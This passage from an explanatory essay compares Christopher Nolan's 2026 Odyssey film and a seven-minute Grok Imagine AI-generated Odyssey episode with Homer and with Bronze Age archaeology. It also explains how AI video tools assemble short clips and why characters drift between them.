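The word still has meaning. Homer clearly admired pale skin in women. When Athena makes Penelope more beautiful, she makes her whiter than ivory. An illustrator who followed every adjective would give Helen pale arms, and Nyong'o's Helen departs from the text to that extent.

The idea that Helen was blonde is very old, but it doesn't come from Homer, who says she has lovely hair and doesn't mention its colour. Some older English translations call her "fair-haired", where "fair" means beautiful but is easily misread as blonde. Homer regularly uses the Greek word for blond or light brown hair, *xanthos*, to describe her husband, Menelaus. Sappho does apply it to Helen, in a poem from around 600 BC.

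The same literal reading gives an unclear picture of Odysseus. At 16.175 Athena removes his disguise as an old beggar, and he becomes *melanchroiēs* again, a word made from "black" or "dark" and "skin". In A. T. Murray's 1919 translation he "grew dark of color", while in Robert Fagles's his "ruddy tan" returns. Fagles's version is a reasonable guess, because the scene is about Odysseus looking young and strong again, but the Greek gives no reason for the colour. His beard is dark too, yet elsewhere Athena says she will take the *xanthos* hair from his head, so he seems to have had light hair and a dark beard, unless the poet was inconsistent.

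Homer describes Odysseus's herald Eurybates more fully. The disguised Odysseus, trying to convince Penelope that he once met her husband, tells her that Eurybates was round-shouldered, dark-skinned and curly-haired (19.246), and that Odysseus valued him above his other companions because they thought alike. Tales of Times Forgotten translates the word for "curly-haired" as "wooly-haired", and some readers have taken Eurybates for an African. He may have been one, but his skin and hair don't prove it, since Homer gives Odysseus dark skin and the same sort of hair.

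The Ethiopians appear within the first twenty-five lines. Poseidon is away at their feast when the other gods decide to send Odysseus home (1.22–24). Ancient writers explained the name as "burnt-faced", and Greeks later used it for Black Africans generally. The blog cites the passage as proof that the *Odyssey* contains Black people. That is a fair reading, although Homer never describes the Ethiopians and places them at the two ends of the earth, where the sun rises and sets. The underworld scene is more useful for an argument about beauty. Odysseus says there that one dead warrior was the handsomest man he ever saw except for Memnon, who was king of the Ethiopians in Greek tradition.

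These words reflect a person's health, sex and time outdoors at least as much as ancestry. Greeks of Homer's time did not divide people into white and black races, so neither Helen's white arms nor Odysseus's dark skin places them in a modern racial category. The blog concedes that its evidence fits an olive-skinned Greek American actor as well as a Black one. It also cites Roman wall paintings of a dark brown Odysseus, but these are weak evidence because Roman painters commonly made men darker than women. Archaeology is slightly more informative than the poem. DNA from Late Bronze Age graves suggests that the people buried there mostly had dark hair and brown eyes and were fairly close relatives of modern Greeks. By that standard, neither Nyong'o nor the blonde Helen of the X post looks like a typical Spartan, and Matt Damon doesn't look like a typical Ithacan.

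A text can show whether an actor matches a description, but whether a director should look for a match depends on what the director is trying to do. *‘Everybody’s a sucker for a dog’* (Italie, 2026) reports that Daniel Mendelsohn, who published a translation of the *Odyssey* in 2025, defended Nyong'o's casting as a way to "provoke, challenge and discomfit how we think about beauty and identity". New Lines Magazine's *The Odyssey Wars* opens with lines from *Omeros*, an epic by the St Lucian poet Derek Walcott, whose Helen has a "head of ebony" and swings her plastic sandals on a beach. Walcott was writing a new poem, and nobody expected it to match the old one. Nolan kept Homer's title, so it is fair to ask how far he can claim the same freedom. The University of Sydney's *The Odyssey* (2026) finds some hubris in that decision.

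### Nolan's film against the three standards

Most complaints about Nolan's film concern the Late Bronze Age. The archaeologist Michael Shanks lists the main ones in *Christopher Nolan’s Odyssey* (2026): helmets from the wrong period, Viking ships, and an Agamemnon who looks like Batman. All three complaints describe the film accurately.

In Nolan's film, Odysseus's ship is a modern copy of a Norse type that did not exist until more than fifteen hundred years after the poem. According to Mental Floss, Nolan wanted a working vessel, with its own crew, that could survive open water. Claire Lyons, a curator of antiquities at the Getty Villa in California, says in Migdol and Suaya (2026), *What Scholars of Antiquity and Ancient Myth Really Thought of The Odyssey*, that the tall bow and stern "worked well enough" for the merchant ships in Bronze Age art. But Odysseus is bringing soldiers home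 from a war, and Homer gives him rowing galleys. The hull is also wrong, because Norse builders overlapped the planks and riveted them together, while shipwrights in the Bronze Age Mediterranean fitted them edge to edge with wooden pegs and joints.

The clothes are also inaccurate. Tales of Times Forgotten notes that Odysseus, his men and Telemachus all wear trousers, which ancient Greeks never wore and thought fit only for barbarians. Eumaeus scolds the goatherd Melanthius for wearing spurs indoors, but the earliest known spurs come from Celtic Europe in the fifth century BC, and Melanthius, a slave, would hardly have owned a horse. The white statues are wrong too. Harvard Review's *Crossing the Wine-Dark Sea* (2026) mentions the film when discussing the persistent belief that ancient statues were plain, when many were brightly painted. Greeks also made very few large statues of any colour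 in the Late Bronze Age.

The film is much more accurate indoors. The great hall on Ithaca has a hearth and two rows of columns that narrow towards the bottom, like those in Bronze Age art. The throne resembles one from the palace of Knossos on Crete, and Penelope's upright loom with weights is also correct. Nicole Budrovich, also of the Getty, was "very thrilled" to see cups like those from Late Bronze Age palaces. Some viewers mistakenly objected to the crests on the helmets because Bronze Age soldiers wore boar's-tusk helmets. Lyons cites a carved stone from a grave at Pylos, made between 1630 and 1440 BC, on which a warrior grabs his enemy by the crest of his helmet. CANE's complaint of a "truly baffling lack of effort" is therefore too harsh on the sets, though largely fair about the costumes.

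Nolan's defence relies on the poet's time. In CinemaBlend's *Christopher Nolan Invokes Interstellar While Addressing Critiques Of The Odyssey*, he says that the oldest pictures of Homer's characters tend to show them as people of Homer's day, and that the first audience received the story this way. He is right about the pictures, and later artists also updated the characters. A Roman mosaic from the second century AD shows Agamemnon and Odysseus in Roman armour. The defence works reasonably well for Odysseus. Greek Reporter (2025) found his armour broadly similar to that of Greek infantry in the Archaic period, which includes the later part of the poet's time. His helmet is roughly Corinthian, with a more open front so that the audience can see Damon's face. But his crew all wear nearly identical helmets, whereas Greek soldiers brought their own equipment and would have looked far more varied.

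It doesn't justify the trousers, the longship or Agamemnon's glossy black armour. Nolan says that the costume designer, Ellen Mirojnick, wanted expensive-looking materials to show how far Agamemnon stands above everyone else. That is a good dramatic reason, and Budrovich thought the costume worked even though it wasn't accurate. The film's Trojan Horse doesn't match any early period either. A storage jar from the island of Mykonos, made between about 700 and 650 BC, shows how people of the poet's time imagined the horse, with a tiny head and long, thin legs. Nolan's is a beautiful rearing horse made by somebody who has studied anatomy, and the blog doubts that any Greek sculptor would have attempted that pose until several centuries later.

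Nolan's attempts at historical accuracy sometimes make the film less faithful. He adds the Sea Peoples, raiders who attacked Egypt and other kingdoms in the early twelfth century BC, and has Odysseus tell Penelope that "our age of bronze is collapsing". The raids happened, but Homer never mentions them, and people at the time did not know they were living in a Bronze Age. In another scene, Odysseus needs an interpreter to question a captured townsman, who speaks Modern Greek. The blog calls this uncomfortable because it presents the English speakers as the real Greeks and a Greek as the barbarian.

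The fullest criticism of the film's fidelity to Homer's text comes from classicists. *A Homerist Reacts to Christopher Nolan's “The Odyssey”* (Christensen, 2026), published in the art magazine *Hyperallergic*, begins, "This is not Homer's *Odyssey*." Joel Christensen, a professor of classics in New York, objects that Odysseus never meets his father and that the Phaeacians are missing. He also objects that Nolan spends less than an hour on Ithaca after Odysseus returns, when Homer spends half the poem there. Tales of Times Forgotten lists several more cuts, including the bag of winds and Telemachus's visit to King Nestor.

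Length accounts for many of these changes. Reciting the whole poem would take sixteen to eighteen hours, by the blog's estimate, so even a respectful director would have to drop most of it. Nolan also kept things that adaptations often lose, including the broken order of the story, the possibility that Odysseus is lying, and the sacred duty of hosts and guests to treat each other well. The blog praises him for having Menelaus tell the story of the horse while Telemachus listens and gives himself away by crying. It treats this as a clever transfer from the Phaeacian scenes, but the scene is closer to Homer than that, since Telemachus already weeps at Sparta in Book 4 of the poem, and Menelaus talks about the horse there.

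Homer's first line calls Odysseus *polytropos*, a man of many turns, which describes both his winding route and his cunning mind. Nolan's film leaves out his best trick. In the poem, he tells the Cyclops that his name is Nobody, so when the blinded giant shouts that Nobody is killing him, the neighbours leave. The Greek also contains a pun, because one form of "nobody" sounds like the word for cunning. The trick would have taken a minute or two of screen time, so length does not explain Nolan's change to the character.

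Damon's Odysseus is also nicer than Homer's. He plucks his bowstring to warn opponents before he shoots, and he spares some of the suitors. Homer's Odysseus kills all of them, even those who beg for their lives, and then has his son execute the slave women who had slept with them. Mendelsohn saw "no cleverness, no humor, no wily charm" in the film's Odysseus and compared him with the guilty heroes of Nolan's earlier films. Shanks similarly argues in *On Ezra Klein’s review of Nolan’s Odyssey, New York Times July 31* (2026) that the film's structure has many turns but its hero has only one. Gareth Hinds, who adapted the poem as a graphic novel, wondered how much one can change a main character before the story becomes a different one. This is the most serious complaint about the film's fidelity, because it would still apply if all the helmets were accurate.

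Emily Wilson gives the harshest verdict. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes her saying that "the writing is abysmal" and that none of the characters has convincing motives. On the radio programme *Fresh Air* (*'Odyssey' translator Emily Wilson says Nolan shouldn't have written the movie himself*), she said the gods were "kind of missing" and described the Sirens as "naked seal ladies", though she still recommended seeing the film. Much of her criticism would apply to an original screenplay, so it counts more against the film's quality than its fidelity to the poem. In her review, *An Uncomplicated Man*, Wilson (2026) calls the jumps in time appropriate for a poem of "tales nested in tales" but dismisses the film's narrative structure as "gimmicky".

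Experts disagree even about particular characters. Wilson thought Penelope's part was so thin that she could not believe in the marriage, but according to the blog, Nolan gave Penelope more character than Homer does. Christensen admired the scene in which Circe turns greedy men into pigs as an example of what film can do for myth. Budrovich was disappointed that Nolan had replaced Circe's palace with something like a shed.

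Other specialists liked the film very much. Lyons said it "does fine justice to the spirit of the Homeric traditions". The historian Tom Holland (not the actor who plays Telemachus) called it the best film of a Greek myth he had ever seen, according to Esquire Singapore's *The Translator of Odyssey Just Slammed Christopher Nolan’s Movie* (2026). Several others thought accuracy was the wrong thing to argue about. The classicist Sander Goldberg, in *The Odyssey Files #2* (2026), did not much like the film, but calls the early complaints about text and period "silly and beside the point". He asks which text and which period the critics had in mind, and accepts only the white statues as a true anachronism. The archaeologist Owen Doonan, in CSUN's *The Odyssey Offers Fresh Look at Artistic Choices, Evolving Nature of Myth* (2026), treats the quarrel as a chance to discuss how freely artists may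 change a myth. Fagles was similarly relaxed about *Troy*. Sarah-Jane Murray recalls in the Baylor University interview that she asked him about it, expecting complaints, and he smiled and told her that "Homer would be so pleased".

This is a sensible attitude to films in general, and it fits what scholars know about singers who reshaped old stories. It helps less when a filmmaker has promised accuracy and so invited people to check. Nolan never made that promise, and Wētā Workshop, which made many of his film's swords and some of its armour, lists the film's genre as "mythic action epic".

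### A checklist for any adaptation

1. Which period is it? If the makers name one, judge the ships, armour, buildings and clothes by that. If they don't, find the period that most of the designs come from and see whether the rest belong to it.

2. Is each anachronism a mistake or a choice? A Viking ship that can survive a storm is still the wrong ship, but the director knew that. Spurs on a goatherd look more like carelessness.

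3. Would the objects work? RedShark News' *Elon Musk claims Grok will make a ‘historically accurate’ Odyssey* could not tell which way the rowers were heading in the clip that came with the pledge. Rowers facing the wrong way are wrong in any century.

4. What has changed in the story? Note the cuts, the additions and the order of events. A short running time can excuse a missing episode, but it does not excuse an invented one.

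5. How does Odysseus get out of trouble? In Homer it is usually by talking, lying or waiting, often with a goddess's help. An adaptation that makes him simply brave, or simply sad, has lost more than one that leaves out the bag of winds.

6. Does the same rule apply to every face? Anyone who insists on Helen's white arms should also want a dark-skinned Odysseus and a dark, curly-haired Eurybates.

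7. Can anybody know? Neither the poem nor archaeology can settle what the Sirens looked like or exactly what colour Helen's hair was, so an adaptation should neither gain nor lose marks for its answer.

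## October 2026: how Episode 1 was made and what it shows

On Friday 23 October 2026, three months after the pledge, the Grok Imagine account posted a seven-minute video on X. *Grok drops first seven minutes of AI-generated ‘Odyssey’* (bdnews24.com, 2026) quotes the full post, which began "Watch Episode 1 of our Odyssey series made with Grok Imagine." The post credited Wonder Studios and the director Dev Walker with a "creative collaboration", and invited people to comment if they wanted "a full breakdown of how it was done". *Grok dévoile les 7 premières minutes de son Odyssée* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Musk also shared the episode on X.

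Musk had promised a film in July, so the word "series" was a change. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that the post gave no number of episodes, and neither SpaceXAI nor Wonder Studios answered his request for comment. The change does not by itself break the pledge, since an editor could join the episodes into a film once there are enough of them. It also lets the company release episodes as they are finished without committing to a total number.

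Wonder Studios announced the episode with the line "Homer didn't have Grok. We do." GeekTyrant's *Elon Musk Challenges Christopher Nolan With an AI-Generated THE ODYSSEY* (2026) describes the line as funny, since Homer didn't need Grok. After Musk's pledge, X also promoted Grok Imagine by offering three cash prizes of up to $100,000 for prompts that demonstrated its video and voices, according to GamesRadar+'s *Christopher Nolan can rest easy*. Nothing indicates that Episode 1 came out of that competition.

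The breakdown would have answered most questions about how the studio worked. EconoTimes' *Grok Imagine Introduces Seven-Minute AI-Generated Version of ‘The Odyssey’* (2026), published two days after the release, mentions the offer, but later coverage gives no sign that either company followed it up. Outsiders therefore have to rely on the tool's documentation, the studio's earlier work and the video itself to describe the method.

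### Wonder Studios and Dev Walker

The filmmaker Justin Hackney and the entrepreneur Xavier Collins founded Wonder Studios in 2025. They want it to become the AI production equivalent of A24, the American independent company behind *Moonlight*. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that it has raised more than $15 million, some of it from employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, two of SpaceXAI's main competitors.

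Most public information about Wonder Studios' business comes from its investors, who naturally praise it. Blackbird's *Investment Notes* (2025) lists work for the BBC and Sky, and a music video for the Scottish singer Lewis Capaldi that the studio made with Google DeepMind, YouTube and Universal Music. Commissions like these brought in the studio's money at that point. It also develops its own stories, and was building StoryEngine, a program that combines text, image and video generation so that filmmakers don't have to work across dozens of browser tabs. Episode 1 looks like another commission, but neither company has said whether SpaceXAI paid for it.

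The studio had already made a longer work, *Beyond the Loop*, an anthology of four ten-minute AI films that it released on YouTube in 2025. Each film was by a different person or group. The first, "Memory Maker", is about an artist who creates memories for androids. According to World Screen's *Wonder Studios Begins AI-Driven Anthology Rollout*, the studio's partner ElevenLabs provided the voices, Freepik the images and Kling AI the video, while a company called fal ran the processing. Blackbird counted more than 1.5 million views by November 2025.

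The anthology runs forty minutes, barely the length of a short feature, but it tells four separate stories, so no character had to look the same for more than ten minutes. The studio published behind-the-scenes footage with each of those films, which makes the lack of a breakdown for Episode 1 a little more surprising.

Much less is known about Dev Walker, whom Quiroz-Gutierrez describes as a filmmaker specializing in AI. David Thompson, not Walker, made the two Homeric videos that Musk had promoted in June and July, and Episode 1 does not continue either of them.

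### From short clips to an episode

The longest clip Grok Imagine can generate lasts fifteen seconds. That was the limit in May, in xAI's *Video Overview*, and it was still the limit in November, in xAI's *Video Generation*, so it almost certainly applied in October. Filmmakers who want something longer usually work roughly like this:

1. Script. Somebody writes the scenes and divides them into shots short enough to generate. For each shot they need to decide who is in it, where it takes place, what happens, how the camera moves and what anyone says.

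2. Reference images. The makers settle what the hero, his wife, the house and the ship look like, usually by generating still pictures and keeping the best. They then supply these pictures with later prompts. Gregory Agency's *What one filmmaker learned making a feature film with AI* describes a similar approach by Jenny Krakovsky, who set herself thirty days to make a feature. She kept her 1960s Liverpool consistent with a three-line description of the style and a contact sheet, a page of small pictures.

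3. Generation. The user can start from words alone, from a still picture that becomes the first frame, or from words plus reference images. Each clip can take several minutes to arrive.

4. Selection. A hand may pass through a cup, or an actor may look the wrong way, so the makers change the prompt and try again. Getting the video one has in mind typically takes many rounds of this, according to *xAI’s Cost-Effective Video Generator*, which reviews an earlier version of Grok Imagine.

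5. Editing. An editor trims the clips, puts them in order and evens out the colours. Often only a few seconds of a clip survive.

6. Voices. Grok Imagine can generate speech along with moving lips. The makers can also record an actor or use a separate voice program, as Wonder Studios did for its anthology. A narrator is the easiest voice to add because nobody on screen has to mouth the words.

7. Music and sound. Each clip comes with its own soundtrack unless the user turns it off. If an editor simply joined them, the wind and the echo of the room would change at every cut, so it is usual to lay one continuous track over the top. Krakovsky generated her film's score with AI as well.

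Only the basics of how Episode 1 was made are public. Grok Imagine generated the images, Walker directed, and Loupia reports that Walker and Wonder Studios edited the images into the seven-minute episode. Nobody has said who wrote the script, whether the voices belong to actors, where the music came from, how long the work took, or whether anyone who knows Greek history or Homer advised on it. Loupia's headline describes the episode as entirely AI-generated, but the companies' phrase "made with Grok Imagine" doesn't rule out human voices or other programs.

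Musk promised a full-length film before xAI's best video model could take reference images, though an older model already did. On 31 July, ten days after the pledge, xAI's *Imagine Video 1.5 with References* (2026) announced that the best model would now accept up to seven at once. Each image keeps one thing consistent, such as a face, an object or a location, and a separate voice reference keeps a character sounding the same.

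### The arithmetic

At fifteen seconds a clip, the seven-minute episode needs at least 28 clips, and a ninety-minute film needs at least 360.

These are minimums, and the real numbers are likely to be several times higher. Few shots in a modern film last fifteen seconds. Shots in Thompson's *Iliad* trailer averaged about three and a half seconds, and at that pace Episode 1 would contain about 120. Discarded clips add to the total. If the makers keep one clip in ten, which is only a guess, 28 usable clips require 280 attempts, and a film requires 3,600. A viewer could count the cuts in the finished episode, but not the clips Walker threw away. SpaceXAI may also have given its partner a version of the tool with higher limits than the public one, although nobody has said so.

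The price of generating video probably does not explain why Musk had seven minutes to show in October rather than ninety. xAI's *Image & Video Overview* lists a starting price of eight cents per second of video in November, and more for higher resolutions. At the starting price, 420 seconds cost about $34 and ninety minutes about $430. If nine clips were discarded for each one kept, the episode would still cost less than $350 to generate, and a film about $4,300. A company that owns the tool would pay less. Most of the effort probably goes into writing, judging the clips, deciding what to change and fitting the results together.

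Grok Imagine can generate clips at 1080p from text or a single still image, but only at 720p when it uses reference images. Tech Dev Notes' *xAI Docs release notes* (2026) recorded these limits at the beginning of August, and they had not changed by November. A 720p frame has fewer than half as many pixels as a 1080p one, so a filmmaker who uses reference images to keep a face the same in every scene has to accept a softer picture.

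The filmmaker can get around this by first generating a still with the right face in the right place, then using it as the first frame of a 1080p clip. This takes more work because every shot needs its own still, and it guarantees the face only at the start of the clip. Nobody has said which method Walker used.

### Why faces, places and voices drift

A video generator does not use the clips it has already made unless the user feeds something from them back in. A prompt for "a bearded king of about forty in a torchlit hall" fits a huge number of faces, and each clip starts from different random noise, so the king looks different each time. This is rarely a problem with a human actor such as Matt Damon, whose face stays the same from one day of filming to the next.

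Reference images narrow the choice considerably, but a portrait taken from the front doesn't show the back of the man's head or how his face creases when he shouts. The program has to guess, and it may guess differently in the next clip. *Phantom* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Chinese technology company ByteDance, described methods for keeping a subject consistent as still exploratory, and the main difficulty as balancing the written instructions against the picture. If the picture has too much influence, the character tends to keep the pose and lighting of the portrait, and if it has too little, the face changes. *ConsID-Gen* (Wu, 2026) was still addressing a version of the problem, which is how to keep something recognizable when a program animates a single photograph of it.

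Places also change between clips for the same reason. A set designer plans all four walls of a hall from the start, but the program works from a picture that shows only one side. When the camera turns round, the program has to generate the opposite wall, and it may generate a different one in a later clip.

Users can avoid some of this by extending a clip instead of starting a new one. In May an extension added between two and ten seconds, continuing from the last frame. That frame shows only what is in view at that moment, so a soldier who has walked out of the picture may come back with a different nose. Small errors also build up, because each extension starts from the end of the one before. By November Grok Imagine's users could also set the first and last frames of a clip and up to four moments in between. This gives them much more control if they can first produce several pictures of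 the same man in the same hall.

Voices are also hard to keep consistent. When the program generates speech with the picture, the pitch, accent or echo can change slightly from one clip to the next. According to the August documentation, users could avoid this by assigning ready-made voices to up to three speakers in a clip. They could not upload their own recordings, and at first only trusted partners in the United States had access. A consistent voice is also not enough for a good performance. An actor who loses his temper during a scene builds up to it gradually, but a generated character starts again every fifteen seconds, and somebody has to specify how angry he is by then. This may be one reason the reviewers found the dialogue in Episode 1 so stiff.

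### The seven minutes

The episode begins the story earlier than Homer does, with Odysseus still at home and the war about to start. A narrator with a British accent explains the background at some length before the characters appear. According to *Grok发布AI《奥德赛》七分钟短片，外媒称缺乏艺术性* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, TechCrunch's reviewer described them as one bearded face after another, each shouting a line. They all speak modern English.

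GeekTyrant gives the fullest account of the plot. Odysseus does not want to go to war. He argues about the coming conflict and slams his hand on a table in frustration. Penelope calls him "my love" and urges him to do his duty. Elsewhere, Greek warriors prepare for battle amid shouts of "vengeance!"

The fleet then sails for Troy, and one of the soldiers is seasick. GeekTyrant found the ships convincing and some of the landscapes impressive, and TechCrunch's reviewer thought some moments could pass for footage of real actors on a real sea.

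The war scenes alternate with scenes of Telemachus learning to fight while his father endures the horrors of the war. Telemachus was a baby when Odysseus left, so several years must have passed by then. The episode also includes a battle. GamesRadar+ sums up the episode as Odysseus's first journey, out to Troy. Neither GeekTyrant nor GamesRadar+ lists a god, a monster or the wooden horse among the things the episode shows.

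Much of this suits a tool that works in short clips. Narration can connect largely unrelated pictures. A man who shouts one line and disappears has to look the same for only a few seconds, and an editor who cuts between Ithaca and Troy does not have to make the two places match. The quarrel about the war is harder, because two faces, two voices and a room have to stay the same while the camera moves between husband and wife. It is impossible to know whether Walker chose the material for these reasons, and a human director might well open an *Odyssey* similarly.

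Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes an X user who said that the hard cuts, where one shot replaces another without a fade, made it obvious where a new prompt began. Nearly every film uses hard cuts, but audiences seldom notice them because the light, sound and movement carry over from one shot to the next. If people notice them here, something probably fails to carry over, as one would expect of separately generated clips, but this is only one viewer's impression.

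### Further episodes

No second episode seems to have appeared by early December. In late October, GeekTyrant found no confirmed schedule for one. On 2 November, TechRadar's *Elon Musk tried to prove Grok could beat Christopher Nolan* discussed only the first seven minutes.

The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team* reports that SpaceX's AI group laid off around 60 people who worked on Grok Imagine, most of the team, within about a week. The report was published by the end of November and relies on unnamed people familiar with the situation. Wonder Studios is a separate company and can keep making videos with the current version of Grok Imagine. But it would have fewer people at SpaceXAI to ask for help when something didn't work, and the layoffs suggest that video has become less of a priority there.

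SpaceXAI is still developing Grok Imagine, however. On 14 November the Grok Imagine team announced that users could now create images and video inside the main Grok assistant, according to TecStudio's *Grok reúne criação de imagens e vídeos no mesmo assistente* (2026). The company's November documentation also lists a new, cheaper version of the video model, at two cents a second. Neither change makes clips longer. At seven minutes an episode, a ninety-minute *Odyssey* would need twelve more episodes, and on 5 December there were 26 days left in the year.

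## Episode 1 measured against the pledge

### Length and deadline

The seven-minute video, which the Grok Imagine account called an episode, is not a full-length film by any usual definition. Six episodes of this length would total 42 minutes, just over the Academy's 40-minute threshold for a feature. It would take thirteen to match a typical ninety-minute film and twenty-five to match Nolan's.

The story hasn't got very far either. GeekTyrant lists scenes from Odysseus's last days at home to the fighting at Troy, and Homer's poem begins about ten years after the fighting ends. A ninety-minute film would have 83 minutes left for the *Odyssey* itself. That is tight but not absurd, since Nolan fitted his version, including a good deal of Troy, into less than three hours.

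When Episode 1 came out, 69 days of the year remained, and by 5 December there were 26. To pass the Academy's mark, SpaceXAI would now need five more episodes, or about one every five days. A ninety-minute film would need about one every two days. The first episode came out 94 days after Musk's post, but later ones could come faster, because a studio has to settle the faces, sets and style only once and can then work on several episodes at the same time. SpaceXAI may also have finished material it has not shown. Because Musk named a tool but no studio, a feature someone else made with Grok Imagine could arguably count.

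Musk therefore still has until 31 December to meet his deadline. But a company about to release a feature film would normally have announced it by now, and SpaceXAI hasn't given a release date or said how many episodes there will be. His chance of meeting the deadline seems to be about two or three per cent.

### Who made it

In July Musk wrote that Grok Imagine "will make" the film. In October the tool's account wrote, more accurately, that the episode was "made with" Grok Imagine, and credited Wonder Studios and Dev Walker.

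*Yapay Zeka, Tarihsel Olarak Doğru Bir Film Yapabilir mi?* (2026), from the Turkish archaeology site Arkeofili, reports that Musk wanted to show that AI could tell the story without the traditional Hollywood studios and at a tiny fraction of the cost. Wonder Studios is small and new, but it is still a film studio, and it brought a director.

Grok Imagine had already awarded a filmmaker $100,000 for an AI *Odyssey* in September. TechRadar's *Grok Imagine just awarded $100k to a filmmaker for creating The Odyssey* describes the contest's winning entry, a supposedly "historically accurate" version in which the Cyclops has three eyes. *The Winning Film of the 'Historically Accurate' Odyssey Contest* (Prada, 2026) presents the contest as Musk's answer to Nolan. A Roman mosaic in Sicily also gives the Cyclops three eyes, but in Homer the hero's escape depends on the giant having only one. The award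 to a filmmaker implies that the program cannot make a film by itself.

Grok Imagine contributed more to the episode than a camera does to a film, but a good deal less than making the episode itself. Defenders of the "made with" wording might compare it to an IMAX camera, since nobody says that the camera made Nolan's film. But a camera records a face that a casting director chose and a helmet that somebody built. Grok Imagine produced the faces and the helmets, and Walker could ask for them, reject them or supply pictures to guide the results. Somebody still had to decide that husband and wife would disagree about the war, which shots to keep and where to cut them, and nothing suggests that Grok Imagine did.

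This part of the pledge holds on the looser reading, in which people use the tool to make the film, but fails on the strict one. Even the looser verdict depends on what the companies have said. Wonder Studios used several companies' programs for its earlier anthology, and the verdict would change if half the shots in Episode 1 turned out to come from another generator.

### Armour, ships, buildings and clothes

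Musk did not name a historical period, and the release post did not include one, so the only way to test the episode's accuracy is to check which period the things on screen fit. Few qualified people have tried. According to 凤凰网's summary, TechCrunch's reviewer could not judge the historical accuracy.

*Elon Musk Unveils a De-Queered, Unwoke AI Version of The Odyssey* (Ellerton, 2026), on the LGBTQ news site TheColu.mn, gives the most specific description. Ellerton writes that the warriors wear Corinthian helmets and gleaming "muscle armor", with a metal chest shaped like a naked torso. Ellerton also describes buildings that are too late for the period and ships that look more like Roman galleys. The article credits these observations to "classical scholars" but names none, so they carry less weight than an expert's signed opinion would. Viewers can at least check the helmets by pausing the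 video, because the long nose-guard is distinctive.

If the description is right, the muscle armour fits neither the supposed period of the Trojan War nor Homer's own time. Ellerton dates both the armour and the Corinthian helmet to 600 to 800 years after the twelfth century BC. That is about right for the armour, which became common in the fifth century BC, but too late for the helmet, which Homer's first listeners could have known. The bronze breastplates of their day were bell-shaped, with a few lines to suggest the muscles. Greek soldiers did wear muscle armour and Corinthian helmets together around the time of the Persian Wars, some seven centuries after the supposed fall of Troy.

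One would expect this mistake from a program whose training pictures probably include many film costumes. Radio and Podcast's *Why does the Odyssey 2026 trailer feel wrong?* (2026) criticises films and illustrations for almost always dressing Homer's warriors in armour from much later centuries, including Corinthian helmets, when boar's-tusk and horned helmets would suit the date of the war. Nolan's Odysseus also wears a version of the Corinthian helmet.

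The episode's armour matches Homer's descriptions in one respect, its shine. Bronze flashes throughout the *Iliad*. Greek Reporter points out that Agamemnon's armour in that poem is bright and colourful, while Nolan put him in black.

The ships are harder to judge from other people's descriptions. GeekTyrant found them convincing and Ellerton found them Roman, and both could be right, since a Roman galley can look real. Greek Reporter adds a light hull with a single deck to the features to look for in a Homeric ship. None of the reviewers mentions the decks, the sails or the colour of the bows, and no named specialist in ancient ships seems to have commented.

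Ellerton complains about the buildings but gives no details. A hall like the one in Nolan's film would suit the Late Bronze Age, while a stone temple with fluted columns would be about six centuries too late. Neither Ellerton nor the reviewers say whether the episode contains either one, and no named archaeologist seems to have examined the sets.

The archaeologist Stephan Blum and the art historian Michael La Corte responded to the episode but expressly declined to grade it. According to Arkeofili's summary, they think the promise of accuracy failed before the first frame existed. They use cloth as an example. The storerooms of the Troy excavations contain spindle whorls and loom weights, so the people of the city must have worn woven clothes, but none of the clothes survive. An honest researcher may have to say that the fibre of a Trojan cloak is known but its colour isn't. A video generator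 has to produce a finished cloak, with a dye and a way of hanging, and it often takes details that the evidence doesn't supply from film sets, games and paintings.

Blum and La Corte conclude that Grok Imagine would still have to invent details even if it were given everything from a century and a half of digging at Troy, including thousands of plans, the drawings of pottery and the catalogue of small finds. They think a system with access to excavation reports could find patterns no single researcher could hold in mind, such as how styles of pottery spread, but they object to turning that knowledge into a film and calling the film accurate. Arkeofili makes a similar point in its caption to a still of the episode's Odysseus, noting that nobody has evidence for the fabrics he is wearing.

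They are right that the gaps exist, but by their argument any film would fail, even one with archaeologists on the set, because costumes have to be some colour even when the evidence doesn't show which. The argument also understates the evidence for Greece, where almost no cloth survives but palace wall paintings show coloured clothes. A fairer standard is that nothing on screen should contradict the evidence and that the guesses should be reasonable. Under that standard, a film can guess the colour of a cloak but can't put a muscle breastplate at Troy.

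The argument is stronger against AI in one respect, because a costume designer knows which parts she guessed and can explain why, as Nolan did for Agamemnon's armour. Walker may have asked the AI for a cloak and liked the result, in which case nobody guessed what colour it should be and he could give no reason for it.

TechCrunch's reviewer remarked that every character's skin seemed to be a colour Musk would approve of. In Homer, however, Odysseus and his herald Eurybates are dark-skinned. The *Iliad* places Eurybates in the Greek camp at Troy, so he belongs in this part of the story, but GeekTyrant's account does not mention him. If he is missing, that may only be because the episode is seven minutes long. If he appears with pale skin, the episode departs from the text in the same way that Nolan's Helen does.

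The Spectator Australia's *Would Grok's Odyssey be better than Nolan's?* (2026) notes that there is no evidence that Greeks attacked the city at Troy that was destroyed by fire and warfare around 1200 BC. A strictly accurate film of the Trojan War might therefore have to leave out the Greeks, so it is reasonable to limit the test to objects and people and exclude events.

On the available evidence, the armour is not historically accurate, and the ships probably aren't either. No one has properly examined the buildings or most of the clothes. According to Digital Camera World's *Elon Musk claims Grok AI will make "historically accurate" Odyssey film*, Odysseus appeared to be wearing foam earplugs in the clip that Musk shared with the pledge. In Homer, only the crew block their ears, and they use beeswax. Nothing in the published descriptions of the episode is quite as odd as the earplugs.

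### English dialogue and a British narrator

Many viewers first noticed that the characters speak English. An X user whom Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes wrote, "It supposed to be historically correct. Why are they talking in English?" TechCrunch's reviewer made the same point about the lack of ancient Greek, according to *Grok drops first seven minutes of AI-generated ‘Odyssey’*. HuffPost's Greek edition also listed the use of English among the criticisms of the episode.

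The use of English is a weak objection to the episode's accuracy. Films routinely put foreign characters' speech into the audience's language, and Nolan's film is in English too. Viewers know that the dialogue is translated, but they are much less likely to know that a helmet is five hundred years too late for the setting.

The objection is stronger against Musk than it would be against another producer, because he had asked for Homeric Greek himself and then shared an *Odyssey* in English. But his pledge did not mention Greek, so the English dialogue does not break it.

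The narrator's accent matters even less. TechCrunch's reviewer compared it to those in fantasy video games and the ordinary Hollywood epics of the past 25 years, which is a fair complaint about originality but has no bearing on accuracy.

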